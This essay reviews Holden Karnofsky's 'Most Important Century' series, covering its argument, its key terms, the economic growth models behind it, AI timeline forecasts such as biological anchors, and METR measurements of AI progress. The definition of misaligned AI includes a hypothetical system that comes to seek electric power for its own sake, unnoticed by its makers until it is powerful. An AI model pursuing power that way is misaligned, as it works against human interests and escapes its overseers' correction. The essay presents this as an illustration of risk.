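# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series and its emphasis on AI timelines

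## What the series claims and the terms it uses

The "most important century" hypothesis holds that events of the 21st century, above all the arrival of advanced AI, could shape the whole long-run future. Holden Karnofsky argued for it in 2021 in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, while helping to run Open Philanthropy, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on risks from AI. He published a roadmap of the argument, *"Most important century" series* (2021), on June 30 and a summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), on September 24.

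Karnofsky came to AI from charity evaluation. He co-founded GiveWell, whose recommendations direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to charities, and then Open Philanthropy, where he was chief executive and later co-chief executive. *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also lists a past visiting scholarship at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and a current post at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

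The series grew out of Open Philanthropy's research. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, that the organisation was making really big decisions based on one belief. He recalled that he could point to plenty of reports, but that no single place laid out the argument. He planned eleven posts in his roadmap. The collected edition, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, also includes a guest post on why AI might turn out misaligned and several supplements answering objections, and runs to more than 200 pages.

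Karnofsky claimed almost none of the series' ideas as original. The summary page on Cold Takes credits in-depth analyses by Open Philanthropy researchers, especially Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, along with Nick Beckstead, Joe Carlsmith and David Roodman. It also credits years of conversation, and names Dario Amodei among the three people who most directly shaped Karnofsky's thinking. It thanks "my wife Daniela Amodei" among the readers of the earliest drafts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, names both Amodeis as co-founders, Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president.

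Karnofsky, who argues that AI may decide the long-run future, had a family tie to a company building it and later took a job there. This means the funder, the researchers and the author were far from independent of one another, though outside experts reviewed most of the key reports. These ties are no reason to reject any particular premise. Where the series relies on Open Philanthropy's analyses to answer sceptics, Karnofsky disclosed that he was its co-CEO.

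### The chain of argument

Stripped down, the argument has five steps:

1. **A radically unfamiliar future is possible.** Enough technological progress could lead to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. Karnofsky thought it very unclear whether this would be good or bad.
2. **AI could bring that future quickly.** Human minds are scarce, and their scarcity limits the pace of innovation. AI that could do the innovating, and could improve and copy itself, would lift the limit.
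3. **AI of that kind will probably arrive this century.** Karnofsky put the chance at about two in three by 2100.
4. **Humanity is unprepared.** Few people study the possibility, and nobody knows which actions would help.
5. **So the possibility deserves far more attention than it gets,** particularly from people whose aim is to make the world better.

A reader can reject this argument at several steps. Someone might accept the first step but think that expansion into space is 500 or even 100,000 years away. Karnofsky answered that even on this view, people alive today live very near the start of a galaxy's settlement, which is already a strange position to be in. His answer makes the first step easier to take seriously, but it doesn't support steps 2 and 3, which tie the argument to this century in particular.

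The conclusion is also more modest than the headline. Step 5 holds even if step 3 is unlikely, as long as step 3 is likely enough to deserve serious thought given the stakes. Karnofsky asks readers for attention more than action, because he thought that many of the things people might do could just as easily make matters worse. He therefore ends the series with a "call to vigilance" instead of the usual call to action.

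### The vocabulary

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky defines *transformative AI* as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He lists the emergence of humans, the Agricultural Revolution and the Industrial Revolution as events of comparable size. He defines the term by the AI's effect on the world, which leaves open what the AI can do and how it works.

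*PASTA*, the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, refers to any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky expected PASTA to be transformative, but that is not part of the definition.

Karnofsky sketched how ordinary machine learning might produce PASTA. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became good at chess by playing itself, with small adjustments to its network after each game. In principle, developers could train an AI to advance science in the same way, treating steps such as reading papers and designing experiments as moves and having human judges score the results. Karnofsky called this version wildly impractical. He thought it more likely that companies would train separate systems for jobs such as writing papers, criticising designs or checking for errors, and then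 train "manager" systems to allocate the work. Each system might have its own customers and revenue. Eventually, the systems together would cover all the research work that used to require a person. PASTA could arrive this way without anyone setting out to build it, and people may disagree about when it arrived.

Karnofsky uses the term PASTA rather than "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for AI that can match people across the full range of tasks, because he wanted to avoid the baggage of that debate and thought something narrower would be enough. Systems that could run a research programme from end to end would count as PASTA even if they couldn't comfort a patient or command a ship. Karnofsky noted in passing that if PASTA can come before general intelligence, a forecast for general intelligence may understate the chance of transformative AI by the same date. It's unclear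 how much narrower PASTA would be, though, because his own sketch has AIs picking up generic human abilities, like learning from textbooks and brainstorming, on the way to doing science.

*Digital people* are hypothetical, fully conscious people made of software who live in virtual environments. One could copy them, run them at different speeds, or reset them to an earlier state. Karnofsky used them to illustrate what very advanced technology might allow, whether good (a world without disease or poverty) or terrible (rulers with total control over their subjects' environments). They are one possible product of PASTA, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone ever building them.

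*Misaligned AI* is AI that pursues objectives its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a system in training keeps receiving a positive signal when it gains control of more electric power, because doing so often goes along with making money or advancing technology. The system might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and its makers might not notice until it had become quite powerful. He compared this with human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who often care more about status or enjoyment.

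*Lock-in* is a state in which whoever holds power can fix a society's values or rulers for a very long time. Past tyrants have aged and died, and their subjects have changed their minds. In a society of digital people, the designers could program the environment to reset itself whenever, say, the official religion began to lose ground. The supplementary posts in Cold Takes list lock-in as a weak point of the series, since Karnofsky thought he should have done more to explain how AI would bring it about. He also thought he should have done more to explain how complete automation has to be before the predicted consequences follow. Both gaps are substantial, because the first affects whether PASTA's effects would last and the second affects whether PASTA would do what step 2 needs.

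### Two senses of "most important"

Karnofsky gave the title phrase two meanings in the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the weaker sense, this century is the most important for humanity, because "humans as we know them" stop being the main force in world events and this is their best chance to influence what replaces them. Earlier centuries also influenced the outcome, but Karnofsky thought their effects were too chaotic for anyone to have steered. In the stronger sense, this century is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because whatever takes over fills the galaxy for billions of years with stable civilisations whose values are locked in.

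The probabilities form a sequence, each conditional on the one before. The last column below simply multiplies them.

| Claim | Chance, if the claim above it holds | Implied overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | about 2/3 | about 67% |
| Soon afterwards, humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events | at least 1/2 | at least 33% |
| Whatever is the main force can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation | at least 1/2 | at least 17% |

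Elsewhere in the series, Karnofsky put the probability that the title claim is true, in one sense or the other, between 15% and 30%. A note ties this range to the last two claims in the table, so its ends seem to be separate rounded estimates, roughly 30% for the weaker sense and roughly 15% for the stronger one, rather than an error bar around a single estimate. Both conditional steps are stated as "at least", so these figures are closer to lower bounds than to central estimates. Karnofsky also warned that he did not mean to be precise.

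Critics have complained that the central claim is too vague to test, and that it shifts. Their most basic objection is that Karnofsky never gave a measure of importance for comparing centuries. Without one, a reader who agrees that AI will be a very big deal may feel persuaded of something much stronger. Critics have made similar complaints about the term "transformative AI". By one estimate, the world economy roughly tripled during the 80 years of the Industrial Revolution and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. On some readings of the term, then, the software of the computer age already counts as transformative AI.

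The definitions partly resolve this. They separate the claim that transformative AI is coming from the claim that it makes this century the most important, and they put a number on each, so someone can accept the first row of the table and reject the rest. PASTA is also a more precise term than transformative AI, because one can at least ask which parts of research still need a person. But its definition doesn't specify how much science has to speed up, so automating research over decades would fit.

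The charge that the definition shifts has some force, particularly against the stronger sense. In the roadmap, whatever takes over *will* create stable galactic civilisations. In the post with the probabilities, it will *be able to* create them. In the supplement on definitions, enough of the locking-in has to happen *this century*. Being able to do something is a lower bar than doing it by 2100, yet the second and third claims get the same odds, at least one in four if PASTA arrives.

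Karnofsky also wrote on Cold Takes that he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a "wake-up call", and that he would still consider the series mostly right if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now. This is a reasonable view, but it means the title could be literally false without much damage to the argument. The superlative also matters little in practice, since a person deciding what to do about AI would probably decide the same way whether this century is the most important or the third most important.

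### Timelines and takeoff speed

Two other terms, *timelines* and *takeoff speed*, are easy to confuse. Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how fast AI's abilities and effects grow once AI is near or past that level. If AI first matches human researchers in 2055 and remakes most of science and industry within two years, the timeline is long and the takeoff is fast, so people have decades to prepare but almost no time to react. If AI reaches that level in 2028 and the same changes take thirty years, the timeline is short and the takeoff is slow, so people have almost no time to prepare but decades to react.

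Open Philanthropy's researchers kept these ideas separate from the start. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled an early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." *Soon* referred to timelines, *fast* to takeoff speed, *big* to economic growth and transformation, and *bad* to catastrophic risk. The team wrote separate reports under each heading. Carlsmith added that one aim was to let a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the organisation follow its reasoning and either be persuaded or show where it went wrong. The team's model was GiveWell's public write-ups on charities that distribute malaria bednets.

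None of the four implies the others. AI could come soon and spread slowly, or transform the economy without causing a catastrophe. In Karnofsky's sequence of probabilities, the first concerns only *soon*. The second, that humans lose their central place "soon afterward", depends mostly on *fast* and *big*. The series devotes much more space to the first. Four of its posts deal almost entirely with the year of arrival, and Karnofsky wrote that this is probably the single number he would most value a good estimate of.

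## Why this era might be unusual, and how AI could speed it up

Karnofsky's early posts in the series argue that the present is a strange time whatever happens with AI, because humanity may be near the very start of settling the galaxy and because the economy can't keep growing at today's rate for long. Another post explains how the ability to copy minds could make growth much faster. None of these arguments gives a date for AI. They matter because many people, including Karnofsky for many years, have found the "most important century" hypothesis too wild to take seriously.

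### Near the start of a galaxy's history

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky starts from the premises that humanity could eventually settle the galaxy and that nobody else seems to have done so yet. If humanity does settle it, people alive today are among the earliest members of a civilisation that may last for billions of years.

Even a delay of 100,000 years hardly matters, because it is less than 0.01% of the time it would take to reach the outer edge of the Milky Way at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, which is about 1.4 billion years. Karnofsky thought the 1.4 billion years was probably a massive overestimate of the time needed.

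To reject the conclusion, a reader has to think that the galaxy will never be settled. Karnofsky listed many ways this could be true, including that settlements on other planets might be infeasible, that people might choose not to build them, or that humanity might die out without leaving behind an AI that could spread in its place. He put the combined probability of these and other possibilities above 50%. But he didn't think anyone should be nearly certain that settlement will never happen, because that requires great confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of people in the far future.

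The second premise raises the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens in a galaxy with so many stars. Karnofsky favoured the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that humanity has already taken the least likely steps towards filling the galaxy. He said that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his view substantially, because whatever had stopped those beings would probably stop humans too.

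This is a decent argument that the era is special, but an era of 100,000 years contains 1,000 centuries, and nothing so far picks out this one. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill raised a related objection. He argued that there are a great many times at which a person could live, so the chance that any particular one is the most important is tiny. Karnofsky restated the objection in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post about how much proof such forecasts need, by counting centuries instead of people. The last two rows below give his reply, which uses different assumptions.

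| Assumption | Centuries to choose from | Starting chance for any one century |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's future is about as long as its past | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Civilisation lasts for billions of years | tens of millions | below 1 in 10 million |
| A galaxy-wide civilisation launches at some point in the next 100,000 years | 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| There is a 10% chance that it launches in the next 10,000 years | 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |

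Karnofsky argues that the centuries in a very long future are not equally important. If a civilisation ends up stable for billions of years, the century that launches it matters far more than those that follow, and the launch has to come early. The 10% assumption is the safer way to reach the 1 in 1,000 figure, because it doesn't require settlement to be certain.

The reply still leaves a large gap. Karnofsky called it roughly 100-fold, though his own estimate of 15–30% implies 150- to 300-fold. Evidence can close a gap that large. Any given century was very unlikely to contain the first Moon landing, yet we know the 20th did. But people watched the Moon landing happen, whereas the case for this century rests on a forecast. Karnofsky pointed to features of the present that narrow the gap before anyone looks at AI in detail, such as how recently people built the first programmable computers,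 but he didn't estimate by how much.

The reply also links a century's importance to the launch of a galaxy-wide civilisation. This century could bring an AI revolution as large as the Industrial Revolution, but if that is only one of several revolutions before the launch, a later century might matter more.

### A growth rate that cannot last

The economic argument narrows the window from 1,000 centuries to about 80. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, took growth of 2% a year, his rough figure for the richest economies, and asked how long it could continue:

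- At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years. Over 8,200 years it would double about 234 times, and 1.02⁸²⁰⁰ is about 3×10⁷⁰.
- A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5×10¹² times that of the Sun, and the Sun's mass is about 2×10³⁰ kg. If all of it were hydrogen, the lightest element, at 1.67×10⁻²⁷ kg per atom, the galaxy would contain about 5.4×10⁶⁹ atoms.
- Nobody could bring in matter from beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light.

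So every atom in the galaxy would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Energy use would reach a limit sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match the output of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500 years.

Steady growth therefore has to end. It could slow to stagnation, or a catastrophe could cause a collapse. Growth could also speed up and reach the limits sooner, which Karnofsky called an explosion. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20 years.

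Some readers objected that economic value could keep growing without using more atoms, because people could keep finding better ways to live and pay more for them. Karnofsky replied with a deliberately absurd case in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He assumed that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the whole world now produces in a year, that a person could live an entire year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy could be such a person. Growth of 2% a year would still reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 years, but he used ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds about 120 years.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people's years would have to be worth 20 billion times more.

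He granted that this doesn't prove such growth impossible. But he thought that anyone who understood value well enough to create that much of it would probably arrange matter in the best way fairly quickly, instead of improving things by 2% a year for thousands of years. That seems right, at least if the 2% refers to real improvements in people's lives and not to an accounting convention.

A limit on growth that is thousands of years away does little to make this century special. If today's growth rate could last for 82 more centuries and were equally likely to end in any of them, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2%. That includes the chance of a slow slide into stagnation, which would hardly make this the most important century. From this limit alone, Karnofsky claimed only that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. To argue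 that growth is likely to explode within decades, he also needed a mechanism that could cause it.

### The feedback loop

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky illustrates a mechanism from growth economics with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. In standard models, output depends on labour, on capital such as machines and energy sources, and on productivity, meaning how much a given amount of labour and capital can produce. People supply the labour and also have the ideas that raise productivity. If extra output lets a society support more people, those people have more ideas, which raise output further and so support still more people.

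*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman's 2020 analysis for Open Philanthropy, gives a simple example. An economy starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double its workers, factories and skills, which doubles output. It also doubles its technology, so output doubles again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation triples every input, and output rises ninefold to 36. By the same rule, the generation after that multiplies output by 49. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled each generation.

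Growth has not kept accelerating like this for the last couple of centuries. Karnofsky blamed the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as societies get richer. Extra output used to let parents raise more children, but now it mostly makes people richer, so it no longer leads to more minds. Children are also slow and expensive to raise, which makes this hard to reverse by ordinary means.

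PASTA would restore this feedback loop. A society with AI that can do research could spend its extra output on more computers, run more AI researchers on them, and use their ideas to produce more output, without waiting twenty years for each new researcher to grow up.

Ideas seem to get harder to find, so the loop accelerates growth only if the number of minds rises faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. In a report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson noted that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years while output per person has grown at a constant rate. As population growth slows, models that fit this record predict slower growth. Davidson concluded that both stagnation and explosive growth, which the report defines as more than 30% a year, are plausible. On this view, steady growth of a few percent is hard to sustain without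 something like PASTA, and forecasting that it will continue is also a fairly strong assumption.

### The historical evidence for acceleration

Roodman also tested whether the loop fits the historical record, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random shocks, his model is g = s·yᴮ, where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date.

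Karnofsky summarised the result as explosive growth by 2043–2065. In Roodman's model, the median date for the economic curve to reach infinity is 2047, with a 95% range from 2031 to 2063. The model contains no information about AI, and Karnofsky presented it as a reason to keep an open mind about rapid change, not as a forecast of when PASTA will arrive.

Roodman acknowledged that the model underestimates growth during the industrial revolution. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and ran it forward, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Repeating the test for 1870 and 1913 also gave results above the 90th. The model also predicts faster growth since 1990 than the world has had. Roodman took its prediction of infinite output as a sign that it breaks down at some point, and in a version where growth used up natural resources, the explosion turned into a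 crash. He thought the projection only made an upswing in the next century somewhat more plausible.

A similar extrapolation has failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the trend in world population and, apparently as a joke, projected an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The demographic transition broke the trend, and population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

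The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted that past growth followed a pattern that could be extrapolated. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century, and found very little support for it. Most of the early data are extremely unreliable. For example, one influential set of population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off transition explains that at least as well as a long-running acceleration.

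A commenter on Garfinkel's post accepted much of the criticism of the data, but argued that a model with separate growth eras needs more adjustable numbers than one with smooth acceleration and fits the better data from after 1500 badly. Garfinkel also tested a stronger claim than Karnofsky's series needs. He tested whether the growth rate is strictly proportional to size, which means that B equals 1, but any B above zero eventually produces an explosion.

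Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* considers what would follow if Garfinkel were right. It draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2000 treated history as a sequence of distinct growth modes: foraging, farming and industry. Hanson calculated that if the next shift resembled the earlier ones, the economy might come to double every two weeks or less. Karnofsky thought that on this picture his own conclusions would survive but his arguments would be somewhat weaker. They may be weaker than he suggested, because two past shifts are little evidence for the size of a third, let alone its timing, and he conceded that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern. The history does support a more modest conclusion, that growth rates have changed enormously before and a further change shouldn't be ruled out merely because the last two centuries were steady.

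### Automating almost everything

The theoretical case depends on how complete the automation is, not on ancient population figures. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky called this the weakest point in the series. Even if AI did 99% of the work of advancing science and technology, the other 1% could still hold up progress. For example, AI might design experiments that only people can run, or treatments that regulators take years to approve.

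How much AI speeds up a process depends on the share of time taken by the work it doesn't speed up. Suppose a new drug needs two years of discovery and eight years of trials. If AI cut discovery time to zero, the drug would still take eight years, so the whole process would be only 25% faster.

Karnofsky accepted that he hadn't shown how AI would get around such bottlenecks, but he replied that the automation need not cover the whole economy. AI systems that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough, since each helps to produce more of the others. This loop could bring explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power even if hospitals and courts changed little.

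Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put much more weight on bottlenecks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI's abilities will. They also use medicine as their example, where AI may speed up drug discovery while trials still take years. They ask whether simulated testing and reformed regulators could shorten this delay, which means the speed of change depends partly on political choices.

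Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Karnofsky mainly about whether an automated sector could grow very large without depending on slow human institutions. A mine or a solar farm on Earth needs land, permits and a grid connection, and a government can refuse all of them. Space would have fewer such obstacles, but the first factories and launches would still have to start on Earth. Karnofsky's small loop makes a growth explosion more plausible, but he didn't show that its early stages could avoid the delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

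World economic growth has not exploded so far. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. At 3.1% a year the economy doubles in about 23 years, while at 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, it would double in less than three. The AI boom is already offsetting some of the damage from high oil and gas prices. But the economies gaining most have close ties to the AI hardware supply chain, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The boost comes largely from spending to build AI, and an ordinary investment boom would look much the same.

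These figures are good evidence that the loop isn't yet running on a large scale, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because an explosion would be well under way before it showed clearly in world growth. An automated sector that made up 1% of the world economy and doubled every year would add only about one percentage point to growth, which an oil shock could hide. Three years later, it would be adding several points a year.

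### Whether the results would last

Even a real explosion wouldn't settle the long-run future unless its results lasted, and Karnofsky's account of how they could be locked in has a gap. In *All Possible Views*, he suggested that whoever ran the expansion into space might choose who governed each settlement and what values it held. But the self-resetting environments that would keep those values fixed depend on digital people or something close to them, so someone who doubts that anyone will build digital people has less reason to expect the values to last.

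Even if it becomes possible to permanently fix a society's values, no one may succeed in doing it. Rivals might each have the technology and prevent one another from imposing a single order, or a society's founders might deliberately leave room for change. This century could then bring faster change than any before it and still leave the large choices to later centuries. In that case, Karnofsky's stronger claim, about all intelligent life in the galaxy, would fail, but his weaker one could still hold, because humans as we know them might permanently lose their central place even if their successors kept changing.

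## When transformative AI was expected, and how the forecast looks now

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. To get these numbers, he looked for things people can measure, such as the cost of computing, and asked what level of them would make PASTA likely. He didn't extend a trend in how impressive AI was, because AI researchers he knew disagreed wildly about which results were impressive.

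Karnofsky's final forecast still rested on judgement. He explained on Cold Takes that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a 60–65% probability of arrival by then, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried some burden of proof. He also said he could sympathise with estimates of 25–75% for 2060 and anything from one in three to 90% for 2100.

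Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10–50%. He found arrival by then plausible but not a good default expectation, because every argument he had heard for it depended on several uncertain things all going right. Even with plenty of computing power, 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data.

### The inputs

Karnofsky drew on three sets of probabilities, and his own figures sit close to two of them.

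| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Tom Davidson's figures are the lowest because he used the least information. He considered only how long people have tried to build such AI, how many researchers and how much computation have gone into the attempt, and the fact that it hasn't succeeded. For example, suppose the chance of success was 1 in 300 in the field's first year, 1956, and that every failed year adds one to the 300. After 65 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 365, and the chance over the next 15 years is about 4%. Counting researchers or computation instead of years gives a higher probability, because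 both have grown so fast that more effort could go into AI in the next 15 years than in all the years before. Karnofsky mainly concluded from this that the history of AI is short and that early success shouldn't be too surprising.

In the survey, published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was about 2061. The answers match Karnofsky's numbers almost exactly, but he gave them little weight. Other respondents, asked when all *occupations* could be automated, gave a median of about 2138, although the two events should come close together. The median for automating AI research was about 2104, which makes no sense if machines can do every task by 2061. Karnofsky concluded that the researchers hadn't thought very hard about it.

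He also doubted that building AI makes someone good at forecasting it, and compared relying on AI researchers to relying on solar or oil companies for forecasts of climate change. Forecasting transformative AI draws on neuroscience, economics, history and probability as well as computing, and no field of experts studied it. The outside reviews of Open Philanthropy's reports help a little, but a reviewer who finds no fatal flaw in one report hasn't endorsed a date for transformative AI.

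### How biological anchors works

The main input was Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which asks when it will be affordable to train an AI model, by trial and error, to do the hardest things people do. Its central calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Cotra compared AI models with brains by treating each adjustable number in a model, called a parameter, as one synapse. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 175 billion parameters, or less than 0.2% as many. To allow for AI being less efficient than a brain, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need to be ten times the brain's size.
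2. A model learns a task by trying it a great many times, so the cost depends on how much computation each try takes. A million tries at a one-second task are much cheaper than a million tries at a task that takes a month.
3. Putting the largest size together with the longest tasks gives a training run that would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world.
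4. Cotra then projected falling prices for computation, from better chips and better software, and rising budgets, up to $1 trillion and beyond. The forecast date is when the budget meets the price.
5. Each of these quantities is uncertain, so Cotra gave each a range, added some alternative ways of estimating the computation, and combined them into probabilities for each year.

The fourth step has a large effect on the date. A $1 trillion budget would cover the run in step 3 once the price had fallen a million-fold, which takes about 20 halvings. If the price halved every two years, that would happen around 2061, and if it halved every year, around 2041. (These rates are only examples.)

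Reviewers argued most about the second step. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay one sentence at a time, even though an essay looks like a long task. If most research can be broken up like this, the training run would be far cheaper. Karnofsky thought Cotra had erred on the side of caution here.

At the other extreme, one alternative assumes developers would need about as much computation as all animals in history have used, in effect re-running evolution. Even under that assumption, the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2100 is roughly 50%.

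### Bounding and pinpointing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 and expected machines to match it by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that such forecasts fail because brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The amount AI needs also falls as people find better ways to build it.

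Karnofsky replied, as he did to sceptics in general on Cold Takes, that he used the method to bound timelines, not to pinpoint a year. He agreed with much of the criticism. Cotra's calculation treats computing power as the only obstacle and assumes one giant training run, whereas he expected PASTA to come from many separate systems. But he thought it would be odd to be very confident that transformative AI *won't* arrive by 2060 if, by then, developers can afford even the most expensive training runs anyone thinks necessary and have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles.

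This is a reasonable defence of the later dates, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a probability above 50% by 2036 would be hard to defend. If someone finds a much cheaper method, the cost of the expensive one doesn't matter, which is close to Yudkowsky's point. Karnofsky acknowledged that a breakthrough could have this effect but saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years.

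Cotra soon moved to earlier dates. In 2022 Cotra's own median for transformative AI went from about 2050 to about 2040.

### Longer tasks

The most widely used measure of progress since then is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

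The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a measured 12 hours could really be about 5 or about 28. The same proportional increase can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

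Cotra, who now works at METR, has had trouble forecasting the measure even a year ahead. In January 2026 the best model METR had measured reached about five hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) raised the guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour figure was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. METR's November update added much longer tasks.

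Time horizons are evidence about automating only part of AI research, because they are measured mostly on software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter even more for PASTA than for AI research, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of science.

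### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, Karnofsky's current employer. Its team examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

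The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. On the public evidence alone, a figure well under two is just as defensible.

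In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that a doubling implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra took no part in the study and hadn't seen the redacted material.

- Progress comes from using more computation in training and from better software. If each contributed half of the old pace and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a factor of 2 to 3.
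- Better software comes from researchers' work and from computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's rough total is 10 times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra concluded that the company had probably already crossed its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration," and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

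The weak assumption here is that computation for experiments stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. He pointed out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computation. If computation grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

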